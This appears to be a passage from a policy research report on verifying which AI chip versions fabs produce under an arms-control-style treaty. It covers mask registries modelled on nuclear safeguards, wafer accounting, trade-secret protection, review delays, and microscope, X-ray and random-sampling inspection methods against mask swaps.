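The nuclear rules also limit the total amount that can be exempted. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of material from safeguards, but the exempted plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material may not exceed one kilogram across the whole country, however many exemptions the state requests.

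An owner might also try to avoid the comparison by registering a revised chip as a new family. The new base set would then need a full examination. Its layout fingerprints would match those already on file, so the software could flag the copy.

#### When held wafers can become several products

Held wafers do not yet belong to a product. After the fifth event, the fab could finish Lot 2 as the N1, the N2 or an unregistered product. The registry should file such wafers under their base set, and reviewers should assume that each could become the most capable chip that set supports.

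The fab could then account for its wafers the way nuclear plants account for their nuclear material. Suppose it holds 400 wafers at the start of a month and adds 200. It finishes 300 as the N1 and 150 as the N2, and scraps 10. It should have 400 + 200 − 450 − 10 = 140 left. If inspectors count 136, four are missing.

Fabs can count wafers exactly, whereas nuclear inspectors must allow for measurement error when they weigh powders and liquids, so even four missing wafers need an explanation. At about 60 large dies per wafer, four wafers could yield 240 chips. If each chip had 13% of an H100's TPP, the rough ceiling for a large ordinary chip with a 1% reserve, the total would be about 31 H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice what the 2025 draft allows outside monitored facilities, although such chips would probably make poor accelerators.

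The fab should declare which build a held wafer will become before exposing it with the first contact mask. It should also give notice before sending held wafers to another plant, which might have different masks. The 2025 draft already requires 14 days' notice before a transfer of AI chips, and negotiators could extend that rule to unfinished wafers.

### Secrecy

Chip makers have good reason to worry about a registry that holds their layouts. Even the list of revisions is sensitive, because a competitor who saw six wiring changes in three months could guess that a product was in trouble before its maker told investors.

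The nuclear rules deal with similar concerns. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must protect commercial secrets. A state can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, and does not have to hand over the documents as long as they remain available for another look. The American regulation lets a plant operator propose a special accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out with only restricted access to the process itself.

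A mask registry could adopt all of these protections, but in return owners should have to keep every registered file for as long as chips made from it remain in use. Otherwise an owner could claim to have lost the data, which would make the fingerprint useless. If an owner could not produce a file that matched the registered fingerprint, inspectors would treat the affected chips as accelerators. The IAEA's model agreement requires states to keep records for at least five years, which might be too short for some chips.

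A treaty registry could not let owners withhold layers, as the US Copyright Office does. Owners could keep the shapes confidential, but every layer would need to be fingerprinted and compared.

Negotiators would also have to decide who sees the registry. Under the nuclear model agreement, the IAEA may not pass what it learns to other states, apart from limited information for its governing board. Under the 2025 AI draft, by contrast, the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. If the same rule covered masks, each government would learn a great deal about the other's chip industry. Sharing only the results of reviews would reveal less, but both governments would then have to trust the technical body's judgement.

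### Delay

Nuclear rules require 180 or 200 days' notice, which would be far too long for chips. The Blackwell delay lasted only about half that long. Nvidia averaged about $2.3 billion in sales a week at the time, so it would probably oppose even a short hold on its main product.

Most reviews could avoid this delay by running while the mask shop and fab are at work. Even for a metal-only change from held wafers, a review that began at tape-out would have about five weeks before the first chips were ready to package, and the maker would lose time only if the review ran longer. But a party could seize finished wafers after a failed review, so a new base set should wait for approval before production, and wafers under review should stay in monitored storage.

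Nuclear regulators also reduce delays by getting involved early, an approach known as safeguards by design (Whitlock, 2024). It can take considerable state resources at the start, but it reduces the need to add inspection equipment after an operator has built or modified a plant. *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (Council of the European Union, 2025) approved new EU safeguards rules. According to the legislative site EU Monitor, the rules' time limits for declaring complex plants are meant to bring safeguards into the early stages of design.

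A chip designer could show reviewers the base layout and its spare cells before the first tape-out. The two sides could then agree on a list of repairs that would only need to be logged, such as any fix that used spare cells within a certain distance of the fault and did not change governance circuits. The 2025 draft has a similar rule for AI training, in which its technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance and the developer would report each one when it made it.

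Urgent security fixes would still need a faster route. The American nuclear regulator can accept less than 180 days' notice in an emergency or other unforeseen situation. A chip registry could likewise let a maker ship a limited number of repaired chips right after the automatic comparison, while experts finished a wiring review. The limit would have to be low enough that an owner gained little by falsely claiming an emergency.

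## How could inspectors tell which version a fab is making?

A registry records only what a fab has declared. To learn what the fab is making, inspectors have to compare the entry with the masks, wafers or finished chips, or with production records that would be hard to fake.

Suppose the designer of the N1, the hypothetical network chip with 70 masks, left a large reserve of transistors in the base layers. The owner secretly orders different versions of two wiring masks, 57 and 58, and the fab uses them on some wafers to connect the reserve as an accelerator. The other 68 masks are the registered ones. The die has the same size and transistors as a registered N1, and the package can carry the N1's name. The chip can even report the N1's revision number, since the new masks can leave the few wires that set it unchanged.

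Most research on comparing chips with their designs concerns hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made without the designer's knowledge. There, the designer has a trustworthy layout and suspects the fab. Under a treaty, the designer and the fab might be working together, so inspectors would need a reference that neither could alter afterwards. The layer fingerprints in the registry could serve as that reference.

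### Mask data and finished masks

Inspectors could detect the swap at the mask shop by hashing each file as it arrived, because two of the files would have hashes that match nothing on record. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar controls for chips that need high assurance. These are an authenticated handover of design files, strict limits on access and a traceable log of changes, all in place before anyone pays for physical inspection.

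The owner could avoid the check by ordering the two masks from a shop that inspectors do not watch, which would be easiest for a chip maker with its own mask shop. The owner could also file the new masks openly as a small repair and hope that nobody reviewed them closely. Or the mask shop could hash the registered file and then write the mask from a different one, which only an inspection of the plate would reveal.

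Mask shops already inspect their masks in one of two ways. If a mask holds several copies of a chip, a machine can compare the copies with each other. This finds dust and broken lines but not a swapped mask, because every copy would be wrong in the same way. Otherwise, the machine compares the mask with its data file. A die of around 800 mm² requires this second method because the mask has room for only one copy. If an inspector made sure that the machine loaded the registered file, the comparison would show where a swapped mask's wiring differed from the N1's.

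A fab that wanted to cheat could show inspectors the registered masks and hide the others. Barcodes would not help, because anyone who can make a mask can copy a barcode. Inspectors would do better to arrive without notice, pick masks from the lithography machines and the mask store, and seal or mark the ones they had checked.

### The lot record

Fabs move wafers in lots, usually of 25, and their software logs every step a lot goes through, including the machine and mask ID used. An accurate log of the swap would show two unregistered masks. If the fab falsified the log to show the registered ones, inspectors would have to look for contradictions with other records, such as the lithography machines' own logs and the exposure counts that fabs keep for each mask to track wear.

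Suppose the fab reports 450 finished N1 wafers, each with 60 dies that the machine exposes one at a time. Registered mask 57 should have 27,000 exposures. If the fab had made 20 of those wafers with the other version, the count would be 1,200 short. The fab could make up the difference by exposing 20 scrap wafers, but that would use expensive machine time and leave 20 extra wafers in the accounts.

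The fab owns all of these records and could, with enough effort, rewrite them so that they agree. It would probably need help from several engineers, any of whom might reveal the falsification. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production.

The lot record covers every wafer, while physical tests cover only a sample. But it also contains yields, machine settings and customers' names, which fabs guard closely. Inspectors would need only the wafer numbers, mask IDs, exposure counts and times, so the fab could filter out the rest with software both sides had agreed on.

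### Why a check halfway through proves little

A genuine N1 wafer and a swapped one are identical until the fab exposes mask 57. A 5-nanometre wafer takes ten weeks, so if the fab spreads the 70 masks evenly over that time, it uses about one a day, and the two wafers stay identical for the first eight weeks.

On a line that runs steadily, about four in five wafers would therefore not have reached mask 57. These wafers would pass any physical test, even if the fab planned to swap every wafer. Any held wafers would also pass, because they stop well before mask 57.

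The partway check that Wasil and colleagues suggested would still be useful for the base layers, because an inspector could use it to confirm that the transistors match the registered base set, including the size and position of the reserve.

A wiring layer is easiest to examine just after the fab has made it, while it is on the surface of the wafer and an electron microscope can photograph it without harming the chip. The next layer covers it a day or so later. Inspectors would not know in advance which layers a cheat would change, so they would have to photograph the wafer after every wiring step or wait until it was finished. The best place to check finished wafers is probably the fab's exit, where every layer is present but the dies are still on numbered wafers and have not been mixed with dies from other lots.

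### Comparing a chip's transistors with its layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, shows how well a microscope can check a finished chip. Moos had designed four chips during doctoral research and had them made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the team could not alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files. The researchers who examined the chips did not know what Moos had changed or where.

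Each file had ten altered cells. In four places the file showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, and in six it showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip. The examiners ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the file. It checked for added logic by looking for contacts, which appear as bright dots and are absent from filler cells. It checked for replacements by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

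| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The software found 37 of the 40 altered cells among 3.4 million and raised 517 false alarms. At one minute each, a person could clear the false alarms in about nine hours. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. At 28 nanometres, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect that a clean room and a microscope built for chips would improve the results.

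The three misses matter less for a treaty than for computer security. A Trojan might consist of a handful of cells, but a conversion to an accelerator would change many thousands of connections. If each change had even a 50% chance of escaping notice, the chance that 100 changes all did would be practically zero. The exception is a governance circuit, which someone might disable by changing a single cell or wire.

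A bigger limitation is that the microscope photographed the cells from behind and captured none of the wiring above them. The method therefore cannot distinguish two chips that differ only in their upper wiring, as they would if the N1's owner swapped only masks 57 and 58. It should catch a change that uses metal-configurable cells, because those need new contacts.

#### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures in 2026 using a new method. They aligned 50 copies of each type of cell and kept only the contacts that appeared in most copies, which removed much of the dust and noise. Their software then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted its declared type better than any other. It found all 40 altered cells, with fewer false alarms than the original method on three chips but more on the 65-nanometre one.

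They also tested whether sharper pictures would solve the problem by comparing all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scoring each pair by the share of contacts that lined up. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical contact patterns. Most such pairs are opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged.

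A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish these pairs of look-alike cells. Dorschel and colleagues showed in a design study that swapping a few such cells could defeat a processor's security checks. Designers can guard against this by leaving the look-alike cells out of a chip. Doing so added only 0.013% to the area of a 28-nanometre test design. A treaty could require this for the parts of a chip that contain governance circuits.

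Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart on finer processes. They had only one library for each process and nothing finer than 28 nanometres, so their prediction is a guess for the chips that a treaty would mostly cover.

### Looking at the wiring

Inspectors could see the patterns from masks 57 and 58 on a finished chip by stripping it from the front, one layer at a time, and photographing each one. Dorschel and colleagues point out that this is harder than working from the back. The layers contain many materials that each need their own treatment, and software has to compare wire outlines instead of dot positions. Removing each layer evenly across a whole die is also a known difficulty in failure analysis, particularly at 10 nanometres and below.

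Inspectors could simplify the comparison by using a reference chip, an N1 they had watched the fab make with the registered masks. They could photograph patches of its wiring and compare them with the same patches on other chips, without needing any design files.

#### X-rays that leave the chip whole

X-rays can pass through a chip's wiring, so nobody has to strip it. The most relevant technique is ptychography, in which a machine fires a narrow X-ray beam at overlapping spots, records how the chip scatters it, and computes the structure that best fits the patterns. Levi and Aeppli's team started with an Intel processor that cost about $50, removed its package, and cut out a pillar 10 micrometres wide, because the beam could penetrate only about 30 micrometres of material (*The Naked Chip*, 2022).

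A whole die is far too wide for the beam to cross from edge to edge. The team's later version of the method, laminography, tilts the die so that the beam crosses it at an angle, then rotates it and moves it sideways to cover the area. They used it to reconstruct the wiring of a 16-nanometre chip one layer at a time. In a test close to a version check, they put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, and the difference was immediately obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image.

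The drawback is speed. A scan at 19-nanometre resolution took 60 hours for a patch 40 micrometres wide. If the patch was square, an 800 mm² die would contain 500,000 such patches, and a full scan would take about 3,400 years. Levi and Aeppli expect brighter X-ray sources and better optics to provide up to 10,000 times as much light one day. Even then, a full scan would take about four months.

Resolution has improved more quickly than coverage. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, published in 2024 by a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, describes imaging a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. That is fine enough to show the narrowest wires on a 5-nanometre chip. The team recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times the earlier rate. According to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the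 smallest microchips*, the data took 40 hours to collect, and brighter beams could in theory cut this to one hour. At the reported rate, 40 hours covers a cube only about 5 micrometres on each side.

In a follow-up, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues accept that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection, and propose speeding them up by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips. So Harack and colleagues are still right that nobody can image a whole advanced chip without destroying it, but inspectors could examine a few small patches.

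All of this work needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. According to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*, the cost is high but comparable to that of transmission electron microscopy, the usual alternative.

Laboratory machines are less capable. In February 2026, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues reported in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* on an X-ray instrument that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built inside an electron microscope. It showed 160-nanometre wires on a 130-nanometre chip, at a resolution of 75–80 nanometres. The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours for the instrument's previous detector, and they think two hours would have been enough. They first had to thin the chip until only six circuit layers and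 a thin layer of silicon remained, which damages the chip. Commercial X-ray tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which might show the coarsest wiring at the top of a chip but not the levels below.

#### Knowing where to look

X-ray imaging is slow, but that matters less if inspectors only have to decide between two registered versions, such as the N1 and its derivative, the N2. The registry's fingerprints for small squares would show which squares differ, and inspectors could scan a patch in one of them. At the speed Levi and Aeppli reported, the scan would take two or three days.

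Finding the right spot on a chip also takes time. *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that researchers often spend much of their time at a synchrotron looking for a tiny feature. At Argonne National Laboratory, an AI agent has used live images to steer an X-ray beam by itself and find the boundary between two regions of a chip.

An unregistered version is much harder to detect, because the registry has no record of where it differs from the others. Inspectors would have to search at random.

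### How many chips to test

Suppose swapped chips make up a share *p* of the total, and inspectors pick *n* chips at random. The chance that a single pick is honest is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one swapped chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the chips are swapped, a random sample of 59 has a 1 − 0.95^59 chance, or just over 95%, of including at least one swapped chip. The sample size needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the fraction of chips swapped.

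| Share of chips swapped | Random samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of a large run, so 299 are enough for 100,000 chips or a million. But a fixed number of swapped chips is easier to hide in a larger run. About 20 wafers, enough for 1,000 large dies, would be 5% of a 400-wafer run but only 0.2% of a 10,000-wafer run.

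#### When the fab chooses the samples

The formula does not hold if the fab picks the chips. The fab could hand over 59 chips of the declared version, or 5,000, and inspectors would have no chance of catching the swap. The same is true if inspectors choose at random from a room that does not contain the swapped wafers.

Inspectors would need a full list of wafers before choosing any to sample. The fab could commit to the list by giving inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and both sides could then jointly generate the random numbers used to select the samples. Because the list would already be fixed, the fab could not remove a swapped wafer from it after learning which ones the inspectors wanted. Inspectors would have to check the list against the wafer accounts to confirm that it was complete, and collect the samples themselves.

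#### When swapped chips come in whole wafers

The formula also requires each pick to be independent, but a fab normally uses the same mask for a whole wafer, and often for a whole lot. If inspectors took their 59 chips from three wafers, they would in effect have three samples. If 5% of wafers were swapped, the chance of catching one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Inspectors can solve this by taking one chip from each of 59 wafers. A small run needs slightly fewer samples, because each unswapped wafer they rule out raises the share of swapped wafers among those left. If 5 wafers out of 100 are swapped, 45 samples are enough.

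#### When the test can miss a swap

A microscope is too slow to examine a large die completely. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, imaging one layer of an 800 mm² die would take about 3.4 years. Inspectors can instead image randomly chosen squares of the die. If a hidden accelerator takes up 10% of the die, 29 squares have a 95% chance of including part of it. Squares 0.1 mm on each side would cover 0.29 mm² in total and take about 11 hours to image per layer.

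Each chip then has a 95% chance of revealing a swap, so inspectors need 62 chips instead of 59. Imaging one layer on one microscope would take about four weeks, plus sample preparation. Two wiring levels would take twice as long, and finer wires would need slower scans.

Testing the wrong layer is worse than testing the right layer imperfectly, because it misses the change on every chip, no matter how many are tested. For example, a change to masks 57 and 58 would not show up in photographs taken from the back of 1,000 dies, or in 1,000 perfect tests of wafers that had not yet reached those masks.

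### Cost, intrusion and trade secrets

Nobody has run these checks under a treaty, so the comparison below rests on rough judgements.

| Check | What it covers | Cost | Intrusion | Exposure of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing mask data | Every mask from a monitored shop | Minutes of computing per file | A trusted computer in the mask shop | Almost none |
| Comparing a plate with its data | Selected plates | Time on a mask-inspection machine | Inspectors in the mask shop or fab | Low if the machine reports only a match, high if inspectors see the pattern |
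| Reading lot records | Every declared wafer | Staff time | Continuous access to the fab's records | High unless software filters them |
| Photographing stripped chips | Random squares on sampled chips | Weeks of microscope time, and the chips | Inspectors collect wafers or dies at the exit | High, since the images show the layout |
| X-ray imaging | Tiny patches on a few chips | Days at a synchrotron per patch | Inspectors collect dies at the exit | High for the patch, nothing for the rest |

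Hashing mask files and comparing lot records are the cheaper checks, but they depend on the fab showing inspectors all its masks and records. Examining wafers under a microscope costs more but avoids this problem, provided that inspectors can choose from all the wafers. A registry could therefore run the cheaper checks on every file and lot record, and use the microscope for a random sample and for any lot with inconsistent records. A fab that knew any finished wafer might be examined would risk detection each time it used an undeclared mask.

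Checks on the transistors can protect trade secrets better than the table suggests. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which the researchers in Bochum published for others to use, includes their pictures but only simplified design files, which show the outlines of the cells instead of the full layout. To check for replaced cells, Puschner and colleagues' software took its reference pictures from the chip itself. An inspector could do the same with a list of cell positions and code names, although a competitor could still learn something from the list about how the chip is organised.

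Inspectors can't take a similar shortcut with the wiring, because the arrangement of the wires is what they need to check. Levi and Aeppli suggest that a designer could use X-ray images to check whether someone had stolen its intellectual property, but the same images would help a thief. A chip owner could insist that inspectors use a microscope on its premises and leave the pictures there. It could not do that with a synchrotron, so the two sides would have to agree on who operates the beamline and who erases the data afterwards.
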